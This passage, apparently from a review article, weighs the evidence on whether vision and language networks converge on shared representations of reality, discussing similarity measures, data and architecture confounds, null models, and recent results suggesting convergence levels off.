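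Most of these findings are compatible. Two networks can treat the same pictures as broadly alike but differ on which 10 of 15 million are closest to a given picture, and on the distances between pictures. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because networks with the same distances have the same neighbours. Researchers still dispute whether overall similarity grows as models improve. Differences between today's networks cannot refute the Platonic hypothesis, because it is about what networks are converging toward. But nobody has said how capable networks must become before a failure to match would count against it.

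### Reality, data or design

If networks do converge, it might be because they have found the structure of the world, or because they have learned from similar data or have similar designs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that networks represent reality, because the similarity could reflect a spurious correlation. It suggests looking at how networks use their representations in tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what networks are supposed to converge to, and that similarity depends on the items used for the comparison as well as on the models.

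Shared data could easily explain why the networks agree on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues say this much agreement is to be expected when the networks' internet data overlaps. People also choose what to photograph and what to write about, so image and language networks both learn what people find worth recording.

Networks may also converge because their designs are similar. The vision and language models in the main comparison were all transformers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

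The training method can also determine whether the distances in two networks' representations match. A network can double one coordinate of a representation and halve the weight applied to it, which changes the distances but not the output. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to compress and rebuild their inputs. With ordinary gradient descent, the distances did not match closely in any of the 48 pairs at any sample size. With weight decay, they matched reliably once the networks had enough data.

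Experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could test the effect of design by training very different architectures on the same data, and the same architecture on unrelated data. They could separate the effect of reality from that of the data by simulating a world in which red and blue cars are equally common in rain, then training an image network and a text network on records in which most of the cars in rain are red. Both networks would probably learn the false association, and their agreement would come from the records. A better test of the Platonic hypothesis would be to distort each network's records in a different way and check whether the networks still converged on the true pattern.

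Networks can also be compared with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, treats brain activity, like images and text, as a view of the same reality. If the hypothesis is right, larger models and models trained on more tasks or kinds of data should resemble brains more closely. A shared architecture could not easily explain that resemblance, but shared data might, because human interests shape both what people learn and what they put on the internet.

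### The six tests applied to convergence

Researchers have too much freedom in how they test the hypothesis. They can choose the measure, the number of neighbours, the layers and how to prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before comparing vectors. Shi and colleagues found that in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family of language models, the correlation between model size and the neighbour score was 0.84 with this step and −0.92 without it.

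Agreement on neighbours passes Gröger and colleagues' null-model test, but shuffling the captions is a lenient null model because it destroys every connection between the two sets of items. Networks with random weights would be a stricter one because they still preserve differences between inputs. Gröger and colleagues did compare unrelated random networks on the same inputs and got corrected CKA scores of zero, but those inputs were random numbers, which lack the structure of real pictures and captions.

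Koepke and colleagues tested the convergence prediction by repeating the original comparison with 55 language models, including many newer ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the old trend, and their similarity to vision models seemed to level off. On two tests closer to ordinary language prediction, the trend partly continued. These results are the clearest evidence so far against steady convergence, though Koepke and colleagues did not test what happens when vision models improve too.

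Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions made language models more similar to vision models, as the hypothesis implies. Koepke and colleagues extended this to captions of up to 500 words, but the similarity levelled off by 100 to 250 words, well below that between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains only part of the difference.

The proposed mechanism works only if each event has one photograph and one caption, but a real photograph can have many captions and a caption can fit many photographs. Huh and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that representations might match only up to the information they share. The mechanism also does not predict how quickly similarity should rise with model size, so it is much less specific than Bohr's derivation of the hydrogen formula.

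Results in new domains are mixed. Gröger and colleagues found that the neighbour scores between video and language models rose with ability, but only for the larger video models. Koepke and colleagues found a weak rise for video and almost none for sound, possibly because the sound recordings had such short captions.
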